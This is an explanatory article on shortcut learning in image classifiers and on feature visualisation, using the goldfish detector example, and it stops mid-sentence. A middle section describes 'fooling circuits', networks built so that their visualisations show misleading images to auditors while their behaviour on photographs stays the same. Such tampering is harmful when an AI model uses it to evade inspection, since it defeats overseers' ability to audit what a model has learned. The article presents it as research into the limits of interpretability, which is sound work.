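# Adversarial and anomalous inputs to image classifiers: the goldfish detector and what classifiers learn in place of objects

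## The goldfish detector: what was said and what was shown

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and gives a score to each of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish", "flamingo" or "convertible". Developers collect photographs that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its highest score usually falls on the right label, without anyone writing rules for telling the classes apart. The trained program works well on new photographs of the same sort, but this doesn't show which properties of the photographs its scores depend on, and a photograph of a goldfish contains more than the goldfish. Adversarial and anomalous inputs are images that the classifier labels, often with near-certainty, as something no person would. They reveal that its scores can depend on something other than the object. Researchers have made some of these images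 by searching for a classifier's weaknesses and found others in ordinary photo collections.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, a family of classifiers that take a colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the picture has 150,528 in total. Most of the network consists of convolutional layers, which are sets of small filters. The network applies each filter at every position of the grid, and the result is high where the patch matches the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to those results. One filter covers three pixels by three, a stack of three layers covers seven by seven, and deeper layers cover large parts of an animal. A feature is a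 pattern that the network computes in this way and uses in its scores.

The last layer with adjustable weights gives 1,000 numbers, one per class. Each is a logit, the raw score for that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by comparing them all. If z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ are the logits, then

confidence in class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)).

The confidences always add up to one. VGG has no output for "none of these", so it spreads the full hundred per cent over the thousand classes even when the picture shows only fog. The ratio between two confidences depends only on the difference between their logits, so adding five to both logits leaves the ratio unchanged.

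VGG's training photographs came from ImageNet, a labelled collection whose usual version has 1,281,167 photographs for training, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. Simonyan and Zisserman's procedure went through them 74 times in batches of 256. After each batch, it adjusted the network's weights, 138 million in the 16-layer version, to raise the network's confidence in the correct labels. The procedure includes no description of a goldfish, so if a pattern tends to accompany the "goldfish" label, relying on it raises that confidence, whether the pattern belongs to the fish or to the bowl.

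A test on held-out photographs does not show which of the two happened. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, for example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three score equally well on test pictures made the same way, so the test score cannot show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position.

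Shape is a core feature, meaning it belongs to the object the class is meant to name. Position is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended concept. The rearranged pictures are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike those in the training set, and they revealed the rule the classifier had learned. Photographs can contain shortcuts too. Cows mostly stand on grass, and classifiers that do well on cows in pasture can fail on a cow on a beach.

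### The passage about the goldfish

The goldfish example comes from a forum post about language models. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) mainly reported on odd strings of text that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat back. They also introduced a method for finding prompts that produce a chosen output, and explained it using feature visualisation, in which researchers start from a random image and adjust it step by step until it maximises a chosen logit. The post showed four such images from a VGG network, for goldfish, monarch butterfly, tarantula and flamingo. The goldfish image had "scales and fins", and they noted that it was not a picture of a single goldfish.

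The passage then describes a hypothetical goldfish detector for which this check produces an image of just water. According to the passage, the model would have learned the places where goldfish typically appear, so it "would label every image containing water as 'goldfish'", and the developer should get more training data. In the one real goldfish image shown, the patterns that raised VGG's goldfish logit included parts of a fish, which suggests that VGG had not learned only where goldfish appear.

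The kind of check they had in mind exists, and people still work on it. *DEXTER*, by Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, steers an image generator towards pictures that strongly activate a classifier and uses them to explain the classifier in words. So the supposed inference is worth examining in its three steps: the picture shows water; therefore the model learned water and did not learn goldfish; therefore it labels all water as goldfish.

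The observation has some value as evidence. Someone looking at the highest-scoring photographs in the training set would find goldfish in water and could not tell which of the two had raised the score. An optimised image can separate them because it keeps only what raises the score. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, makes this case for the technique. How far such images can be trusted is a separate question.

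An optimised image of water does not establish that the detector "did not learn goldfish", because optimisation usually returns a single extreme example and a feature may have several facets. In one example from the Distill article, an optimised image suggested that a unit inside the network responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Further images, optimised to differ from one another, showed that it responded mostly to fur texture. One of the photographs that activated it was of a spoon. A goldfish detector could likewise yield a picture of water even if scales and fins also raise its score.

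The last step, from a higher goldfish logit to the label "goldfish", leaves out the softmax altogether.

### Water against the competing classes

ImageNet's class list includes sixteen fish. Tench is number 0 and goldfish is number 1, followed by three sharks and two rays. The other nine, from barracouta to puffer, come later in the list. Most of the fish appear in water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that water adds 6 to the logit of every fish and nothing to the logit of a convertible, and that orange scales add 4 to goldfish alone.

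| Picture | Goldfish | Tench | Great white shark | Convertible | Confidence in goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty water | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 33% |
| Goldfish in water | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 96% |
| Goldfish on a dry table | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Empty water, where water adds 2 extra to goldfish | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 79% |

Water nearly rules out the convertible, whose confidence on the empty-water picture is below 0.1 per cent, but it doesn't help distinguish goldfish from tench. If all sixteen fish classes score 6 and the other 984 classes score 0, confidence in goldfish on empty water drops to about 5 per cent. Some class must still rank first, and it might be goldfish by a tiny margin, but a near-tie among the fish is very different from a detector that mistakes water for goldfish.

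Rumbelow and Watkins need the case in the bottom row of the table, and training works against it. In every training photograph of a tench in water, favouring goldfish lowers confidence in the right answer. But this correction can become very weak once the classifier is confident. If the tench's own features add 10 to its logit, the logit is 16, against 8 for goldfish. Confidence in tench is then already above 99.9 per cent, and the remaining error does very little to change how water affects the logits. Water also appears in different settings, and the glass and gravel of an aquarium might well favour goldfish over sharks.

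A feature visualisation made from the logit cannot be used to distinguish the first row from the last, because it maximises the goldfish score without regard to the rival classes. There is good reason to use logits, since the easiest way to raise a softmax probability is often to push the alternatives down, and *Feature Visualization* reports better-looking images from logits. But water can then fill the goldfish image even if it raises the tench score just as much. Finding out whether the classifier labels empty water as goldfish requires running it on photographs of empty water.

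An everyday detector, which answers only yes or no, is much more likely to mistake water for a goldfish, because it has no competing class such as tench. If "not goldfish" has a logit of 0 and water adds 6 to the logit for "goldfish", a picture of an empty pond is classified as a goldfish with 99.8 per cent probability. Suppose the training set had 500 photographs of goldfish, all in water, and 500 of other things, ten of which included water. The rule "water means goldfish" would be right 990 times in 1,000, and its accuracy on a test set from the same source would also be 99 per cent. More photographs would help only if they showed water without goldfish or goldfish out of water; another thousand in the old proportions would leave the rule just as accurate.

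Even a classifier trained on a thousand classes can produce a label from a cue alone, as the imagined goldfish detector would. *DiG IN* (2024) describes classifiers that confidently label pictures of graffiti as "freight car", because graffiti often appears on the freight cars in ImageNet's training photographs. The likely difference from water is that few other ImageNet classes are associated with graffiti.

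### The tank story

Many textbooks and lectures have repeated an older story of this kind as fact. In it, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network sorts the held-out photographs perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures without tanks on sunny days. The essayist Gwern searched for the story's source and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it probably never happened. No version can be traced to a report of the experiment, and the versions disagree on almost everything. In the 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which did much to spread the story, the tanks were photographed on a sunny day. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed.

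The tank story probably began with a question from the audience. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. The research that best fits his description, by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall in the early 1960s, used a processing step that removes absolute brightness, and according to Kanal it worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports. In later retellings, Fredkin's guess became a result. The same could easily happen to the goldfish passage if a retelling left out the "if" and reported that a network had mistaken water for fish.

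Gwern also doubts that a modern classifier would fail like this. Developers now deliberately vary the brightness of training pictures, and a network that must separate a thousand classes, photographed by all sorts of people, gains little from a cue that identifies only one of them. This is close to the softmax argument and has the same gap. One of the real cases in Gwern's own collection comes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, whose project photographed insects of 54 classes in vials of alcohol. Student workers photographed one box at a time, each holding a single class, and the bubbles that formed in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that influenced its scores showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Having 54 classes did not prevent this, since each class had its own bubbles. Similarly,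 in a competition to identify fish in photographs, VGG networks solved the task almost at once but then failed on the competition's validation set, because they had been identifying the species from the boat in the picture. The risk depends on whether a cue is peculiar to one class, and only indirectly on the number of classes.

### Four kinds of input

Researchers reveal such cues with images produced in different ways, and a conclusion drawn from one kind of image may not apply to another.

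Some inputs are generated from scratch, as the VGG goldfish was. A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise but a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. Geirhos and colleagues reproduce an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. Such images show which patterns are enough to produce a high score, though a camera may never capture anything like them.

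Other inputs begin as ordinary photographs. Someone then adds an adversarial perturbation, which changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice but chosen to change the classifier's answer. The object and its surroundings are still plainly visible, so the answer changed because of a pattern that people do not rely on.

Pictures dominated by background can be used unaltered and without access to the network's weights. Choosing one takes only a guess about what tends to accompany the label. One network described a green hillside with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". The equivalent for goldfish would be a photograph of an empty pond, and only this kind of picture directly tests Rumbelow and Watkins's last step.

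Finally, there are natural but unfamiliar photographs, which show real things of a type, or in a form, that the training set did not cover. ImageNet-A collects natural images that several leading classifiers of the time consistently got wrong. These photographs are the closest to the images a classifier receives in use, and also the hardest to interpret. The error may come from the background, a texture or an unusual view, and finding out which requires changing one while holding the others fixed.

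## Generating the image a classifier scores highest

The goldfish image in Rumbelow and Watkins's post came from activation maximisation, a technique that adjusts the picture while holding the network's weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces the technique to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues.

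### Climbing the logit

The program usually starts with a picture of random noise and runs it through the network to get the goldfish logit. It then works backwards through the layers, using the same calculus as training, to find how much the logit would change if each number in the picture rose slightly. For a picture of VGG's size this gives 150,528 slopes, which together make up the gradient. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the picture and repeats the whole calculation, because the slopes change as the picture does. Each step is

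x ← x + η · ∂z/∂x,

where x is the picture, z the goldfish logit and η the step size. After some hundreds or thousands of steps the climb slows near a local peak, where no small change raises the logit much further. A very different picture might still score higher, and separate runs can end in different places. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, six runs from the same noise with the same settings gave similar but not identical images.

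Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were the first to apply the technique to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, as far as they knew. They searched for the picture I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

S_c(I) is the logit of class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Without the second term, the program could often raise the score by making pixel values more extreme. They started from an image of zeros instead of noise. Their network's inputs were pictures with the average training photograph subtracted, so zeros represented that average, and they added the average back at the end.

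Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit rather than the confidence, so that the program could not succeed by lowering the scores of other classes. The gradient of the log confidence in goldfish is the gradient of the goldfish logit minus an average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the current confidences. A step can therefore raise the confidence by erasing whatever looks like a tench. When they tried maximising the confidence, the images were "not visually prominent". *Feature Visualization* suggests another possible reason, which is that softmax is hard to optimise through. With a thousand classes, the confidence in goldfish starts near 0.001 and its gradient is about as small. But an equivalent objective that avoids this problem gave no better images, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

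### A detector with two inputs

Suppose a goldfish detector receives only two numbers, the amount of fish in the picture and the amount of water. Its score is w·x − 2, meaning the fish weight times the fish plus the water weight times the water, minus 2. A positive score means "goldfish". With λ at 0.5, the program maximises

w·x − 2 − 0.5‖x‖².

The gradient is w − x, which is zero only when x = w, so the highest-scoring picture is a copy of the weights. Suppose the weights for fish and water are w = (1, 3), and the step size is 0.5. Starting from the noise (0.2, 0.1), the picture moves to (0.6, 1.55), then to (0.8, 2.275). Each step halves the remaining distance to (1, 3).

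| Picture | Score with w = (1, 3) | Score with w = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fish alone, strength 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Water alone, strength 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Water alone, strength 4 | 10 | 2 |

With the first set of weights, the generated image is mostly water, which gives a developer good reason to distrust the detector. It accepts water alone as a goldfish and rejects a fish alone. With the second set, the image is (3, 1), mostly fish, and a developer might well approve the detector. But a real photograph with water at strength 4 and no fish still scores 2, and the detector calls it a goldfish.

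The image is misleading here because it shows the weights, while a photograph's score depends on each weight multiplied by the amount present. The penalty is the same for a unit of fish as for a unit of water, but a photograph of a goldfish pond usually contains more water than fish. In a photograph with fish at strength 1 and water at strength 4, the water contributes 4 to the score and the fish only 3. Changing λ would scale the best picture, w/(2λ), without changing its ratio of fish to water. A picture of a fish is therefore weak evidence that the detector doesn't rely on water.

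Generated images of real classes sometimes include backgrounds. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, the image for "llama" contained the diamond pattern of the metal fences that often appear in photographs of llamas and alpacas. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares types of direction in a network's internal activations that stand for a concept such as "boat". Images generated from one type had more water around the boats, and more grass or hay around the horses, than images from a type based on the objects' outlines. These images are much closer to the case Rumbelow and Watkins imagined than VGG's goldfish is. But the fence pattern doesn't show that the network would label an empty enclosure "llama".

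### Why the plain search gives noise

In a deep network, gradient ascent as described so far usually produces an image full of fine, noisy patterns with a very high logit, rather than anything as recognizable as a fence. *Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size doesn't help. A long enough run tends to bring out some of what the network detects, but the noise still dominates.

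The noise consists mainly of high spatial frequencies. Any picture is a sum of waves of brightness and colour, where low frequencies are broad, gradual changes and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, but the gradient has far more in the high ones. Researchers can only partly explain why.

One possible cause of these fine-grained patterns is layers that skip positions, for example by applying a filter only at every second pixel. Some pixels then influence more of the next layer's numbers than their neighbours do, so a checkerboard appears in the gradient when the program works backwards. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively suggest another cause in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. They found that the five first-layer edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average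 activation of 90 on ImageNet photographs, against 5.4 for the five with the highest. To use both, the second layer may have to put larger weights on the weak, fine-grained signals. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so following it would change fine detail more.

In either case the noise reflects a real property of the network. The noisy picture does score highly and is closely related to adversarial perturbations. But we can learn little from it about how the network handles photographs, which almost never contain such patterns.

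### What each regulariser does

A regulariser steers gradient ascent towards more natural pictures. The simplest is the squared-size penalty, which adds −2λx to the gradient and so shrinks each pixel value by a fixed proportion at every step. This stops a few extreme pixels from dominating, but it has no direct effect on whether neighbouring pixels have similar values.

Penalizing high frequencies makes the generated image smoother. The most common penalty, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has five jumps, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has one, so the penalty for the stripes is five times as large. Blurring the image every few optimization steps has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, such as the many edges in a goldfish's scales.

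With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the picture by a random amount before each step, so the picture must score well on average over many slightly different versions. Shifting the striped row by one pixel reverses every value, whereas shifting the single edge changes only one. Noise that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid therefore loses its advantage, but a fin is still recognisable after a one-pixel shift. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels followed by up to 8 more, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5 per cent, over 2,560 steps.

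The same article recommends a Fourier basis. The program stores the picture as a list of waves and adjusts their strengths instead of the pixels. It first rescales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, which makes each step change the broad waves much more than the fine ones. Unlike a penalty, this leaves every peak where it was. The two-input detector has only one peak, so speeding up water tenfold would change the route but not the destination. A deep network has many peaks, and the route determines which one the climb reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the Fourier basis steers the climb to a different peak or only speeds it up, partly because the runs stopped before converging.

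Researchers still use these methods routinely. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and combines the squared-size penalty, total variation and random transformations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) damps the high frequencies in the gradient to visualise features inside image generators.

A regulariser can also remove something the network uses. Yosinski and colleagues wanted images that showed only the main object, so they added rules that set unimportant pixels to zero. One of their four recommended settings clears the 90 per cent of pixels with the smallest estimated contribution to the score. If water raised the goldfish logit a little at every point of a large background, this rule could delete the water and leave only the fish.

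A program can limit its search to pictures that a trained image generator can produce, as Carnemolla and colleagues do with DEXTER. The results look realistic, but if the generator has learned to put goldfish in water, the water may come from the generator rather than the classifier. One way to check for this is to test the method on classes whose shortcuts are already known. For one comparison, Carnemolla and colleagues used 15 ImageNet classes for which an existing collection marks all five leading features as spurious, and 15 that have only core features.

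### The goldfish of ResNet-18

Later in 2023, Rumbelow returned to goldfish images with Tagade in *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023). They generated the images from ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They started with random pixels and adjusted them until the network assigned every class roughly the same probability, so that no class had an advantage at the start. Then they maximised the goldfish logit minus a penalty on differences between adjacent pixels. They used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel, with a learning rate of 0.05 for 512 steps.

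They also applied random transformations and tested 125 combinations of strengths, with five options each for scaling (from none to a factor between 0.5 and 1.5), rotation (from none to 180 degrees either way) and shift (from none to half the picture's width and height). They ranked the combinations by path similarity, which here compares the internal activations caused by the generated image with the average for 100 real goldfish photographs. The best combination scaled by 0.7 to 1.3, rotated by up to 180 degrees and shifted by up to half the picture, and scored 0.564. The fifth-best scored 0.560 with rotations of at most 30 degrees, so the exact choice among the top five matters little. All five used far stronger transformations than *Feature Visualization* had.

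Tagade and Rumbelow show four goldfish images, generated with settings that range from no regularisation to the winning settings. They write that without constraints, the search produces adversarial images with no representative features of the class. The penalty suppresses the pixel noise, and the transformations favour patterns that remain effective when moved and rotated. All four images come from the same network and target the same logit, so only the search differs. A reader who saw only one of them could misjudge what ResNet-18 had learned about goldfish, concluding from the first that it had learned nothing or from the last that it had learned only the features shown.

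The winning settings include rotations of up to 180 degrees, so a pattern has to score well at any angle, and the last image can't show whether the network scores an upright fish higher. Tagade and Rumbelow also tuned their method on real goldfish photographs, although they describe it as independent of data. The activations they compared include responses to features of those photographs that don't affect the goldfish logit, so the tuning may favour images that share those features.

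They optimised the pixels directly because they concluded that the Fourier basis made images less representative of the class. The two methods they compared also differed in the penalty, the starting image and the strength of the transformations, so the comparison cannot establish that the Fourier basis was responsible.

### Building the picture from coarse to fine

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, represent the picture as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, each stretched to full size. The program adjusts all the layers at once, and a squashing function keeps their sum within valid pixel values. This method produces recognisable pictures with very little other regularisation.

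In the single-pixel layer, a change brightens or darkens the whole picture, so its slope is roughly the sum of the slopes at all 50,176 positions. The slopes cancel if they alternate between plus and minus, as they do for fine noise. If the slopes across a whole region all point toward more orange, they add up and the coarse layers change quickly. As with the Fourier basis, the method can still produce any picture, since the finest layer alone could produce any noise, but it makes broad structure much easier to reach. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a full theory of why this works so well.

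They applied it to CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with captions, and adjusted a picture to match a written description as closely as possible. A run took 100 steps. At each step, they made 32 copies of the picture, randomly shifted and with noise added, and averaged the gradients from three CLIP networks. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise. Adding the random changes and the three networks produced some structure, but only the full method produced coherent scenes, with roughly the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs. Quality varied from run to run, and some CLIP networks produced poor images for no obvious reason.

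CLIP gives a high score to pictures that contain the description as written words. To keep words out of the generated picture, Fort and Whitaker also pushed it away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". This makes for a better picture, but it would be a mistake when inspecting a classifier, because the network does respond to written words and a developer checking a goldfish detector would want to see that shortcut.

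Other work supports starting with coarse structure. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) generates images for a model that predicts activity in brain regions. For a region that responds to faces, raising the resolution in stages from 64 to 256 pixels increased the region's activation from 3.6 to 13.3 times the average of the other regions. With greyscale images, however, raising the resolution in stages had no clear benefit over staying at 64 pixels.

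### Vision transformers

Most of these regularisers were developed for convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead cut the picture into patches, often 16 pixels square, and let information pass between any two patches at every layer. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) produced what they believed were the first successful class images from such networks. Without adding a penalty, they grew the picture outwards from a small central patch in seven stages, repeatedly shifting it and randomly changing its colours. Other classifiers assigned the intended class to 77 per cent of the images made from one vision transformer, compared with 35 per cent for an older method based on penalties. The objective was equivalent to the logarithm of the confidence, so maximising the logit isn't essential when the image is constrained enough.

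The same group, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, then looked at features inside vision transformers. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) describes one that seems to detect grass together with snow. The photograph that activated it most showed a wolf, but the feature responded only to the patches of background. This is evidence of what the feature detects, but it doesn't show how much the feature contributes to the label "wolf".

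In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) examined why the Fourier method fails on newer networks. The images they generated from a vision transformer for all 1,000 classes had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs, an excess they had not seen with VGG. Their remedy, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average in real photographs. The program can then change only the phases (where each wave's crests fall), which largely determine which objects people recognise.

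The constraints lower the score an image reaches. On one transformer, MACO's images reached an average logit of 5.1. Without its random crops and added noise, the logit rose to 11.7 and the images became less like photographs of their class. When Fel and colleagues removed the Fourier method's transformations, its logit rose from 3.2 to 12.4. A legible image therefore scores high among the images the regulariser favours, but the classifier scores other images higher. Fel and colleagues warn that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature.

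*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from real photographs of the class, instead of maximising the score. This prevents a pattern from repeating across the picture unless it also does so in the photographs. But photographs of goldfish contain water, so matching their activations would tend to reproduce water whether or not the goldfish logit depends on it. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem, and for features inside the network they weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the target.

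They also ran the generated images back through the networks that had produced them. The table gives the share each network assigned to the intended class.

| Network | Fourier basis | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% |

The first two methods maximise the class logit, yet these networks give most of the resulting images a different label. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the images that mislead the network. As with water and the tench, a pattern that raises the intended class's logit can raise another class's logit as much or more.

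## Whether the generated image predicts how the classifier behaves

In Rumbelow and Watkins's goldfish example, a developer learns from a generated image what the classifier will do with photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined whether such images are a reliable guide to this. A first version appeared in 2023, and Tagade and Rumbelow's work on goldfish images was partly a reply to it.

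### A network built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to add a unit to Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when visualised. This is possible because the pictures in a visualisation run look nothing like photographs at any step, so a small extra network can distinguish them. They trained one on ImageNet's photographs and 472,500 pictures saved from visualisation runs, and it classified 99.49 per cent of held-out pictures correctly.

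Let E be this detector's output, 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated picture. Let D be the activation of an existing doughnut unit and F that of an existing feather unit. The new unit computes

max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k),

where k is a constant larger than any activation. On a photograph the first term is zero and the second equals F. On a generated picture the second term is zero and the first equals D. With k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8, the unit's output is 8 for a photograph and 3 for a generated picture. Gradient ascent then produces a doughnut, because feathers have no effect on the output while E is 0.

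The same circuit works for every unit in the last layer. In one version, each unit's visualisation was that of a unit 100 places away in the class list. In another, a filter stored the Mona Lisa, and the painting appeared in the visualisation. The detector's occasional mistakes reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

A second method needs no detector, because generated images usually push activations far above the levels photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues added filters with a threshold too high for any training photograph to reach. The filters did nothing on photographs, so the network's accuracy did not change, but they dominated the visualisations, and all 512 units in the layer gave nearly identical images.

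Geirhos and colleagues accept that such tampering may rarely be plausible. It matters most to a regulator or auditor who inspects a model that someone else trained. But an auditor can still see how the network behaves on photographs by running it on them, because the circuit leaves that behaviour almost unchanged. A goldfish detector that labels empty ponds as goldfish will still do so with the circuit in place.

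### Path similarity

In the fooling circuit, photographs and generated images activate the same unit through different paths. To test whether something similar happens in an unmodified Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues measured path similarity. For each layer, they ranked the activations caused by each of two images and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They rescaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes. The comparison covered ten classes, with ten generated images for each.

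In the first two-thirds of the layers, the generated images scored close to 0. In many of these layers, a generated cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues also compared photographs from NINCO, a dataset of things that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing were much more alike than a generated image and a photograph of its class.

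Path similarity also counts activations that never affect the logit, so an image of a cat without the usual lawn could score lower on similarity yet better show what raises the logit. For someone checking a goldfish detector, it is worse when an image scores high on similarity but misleads the viewer. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training data in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. If the unit's visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, the image passes the similarity check and the viewer mistakes the unit for a cow detector.

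### What the highest-scoring image cannot guarantee

Suppose a viewer has a network's true highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images and both scores, which is more than gradient ascent usually provides. The viewer must then predict the score of a new image. Guessing halfway between the two known scores is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any method, there is a network with the same two images and scores for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The viewer cannot even be sure whether a new image will score closer to the highest or the lowest score.

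This is because a function's highest and lowest points constrain its values elsewhere very little. Two example goldfish detectors, adapted from a counterexample in the proof, score images by the amounts of fish and water, each measured from 0 to 1. The first detector's score is 0.1 + 0.9 × fish − 0.1 × water. The second's is 0.9 + 0.1 × fish − 0.9 × water.

| Picture | First detector | Second detector |
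|---|---|---|
| Fish, no water (highest) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Water, no fish (lowest) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fish in water | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A perfect visualisation of either detector shows a fish without water, but the second detector mostly measures dryness and gives a goldfish in a pond a score of 0.1. Both detectors are weighted sums of two inputs, far simpler than a network that takes 150,528. Of the function types covered by the proof, only a constant or a straight line in a single input guarantees that the visualisation fully predicts the score. If the score is known to change slowly enough between images, the visualisation can support a weaker prediction of whether an image's score is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

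This result concerns the worst case, so visualisations of networks trained on photographs may still usually be informative. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often the misleading cases occur. They found preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. Across 84 units, people predicted activations better when the gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36), but the relationship was weaker over all 512 steps.

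Tagade and Rumbelow object that test sets have the same weakness, since two models can agree on every test image and differ on the next one. That is true, but testing the classifier on a random sample of photographs lets researchers estimate how often it will fail on others from the same source, which they can't do from a single extreme image.

### Images that keep the activations natural

For their main reply, they generated images for 11 other classes with the settings they had tuned for path similarity on goldfish. The table shows how the activations of these images correlate with the average activations of 100 photographs of each class. The correlations are averaged over all layers, without Geirhos and colleagues' rescaling.

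| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For "mosquito net" on ResNet-18, their image scored 0.61, compared with 0.33 for one made with the standard Fourier method. So the low similarity that Geirhos and colleagues found depends at least partly on how the images are made.

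The new images are not necessarily more natural than photographs. Each photograph has its own background and pose, which pull its activations away from the average of a hundred photographs, while a generated image can consist mainly of patterns that many of the photographs share. The advantage of 0.04 on ResNet-18 is also smaller than the spread of 0.06 that Tagade and Rumbelow report for their images. An image of a cow on grass would still pass this test, and Tagade and Rumbelow say that they do not address the fooling circuits.

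### Clearer images and confident viewers

More recent methods produce clearer images, but a clearer image does not necessarily predict the classifier's behaviour better. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well generated images matched a class name and to describe images in their own words, and VITAL's images did best. CLIP classified 67 per cent of VITAL's ResNet-50 images as the intended class, compared with 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs. But if a goldfish detector had learned to detect water, a method that generated a clear goldfish from it would do well in such a study and mislead the developer about what it had learned.

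Choosing among several runs can introduce the same bias. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* reports that the run with the highest activation for a face region did not clearly produce the most face-like image, and recommends choosing a representative by eye. A developer who chose the most fish-like of several goldfish images could discard the one that showed water.

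Some experiments ask people to predict activations. Participants see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new photographs activates it more. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people beat chance with generated images but do better with real photographs. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this design. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for ResNet-50, compared with 50 per cent by guessing, apparently because the weakly activating images let them rule out the wrong answer.

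Colin and colleagues showed people a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that activated it and heatmaps of where it responded. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, had the lowest score of the six networks tested, 71 on a scale where 50 is chance. Yet DINOv2's features received the highest confidence ratings of the six in a companion task, in which people described features in words, so confidence about what a feature meant was a poor guide to accuracy.

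Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose replacing the single extreme image with a set of natural-looking ones. If p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) is its score, they draw images with a probability proportional to

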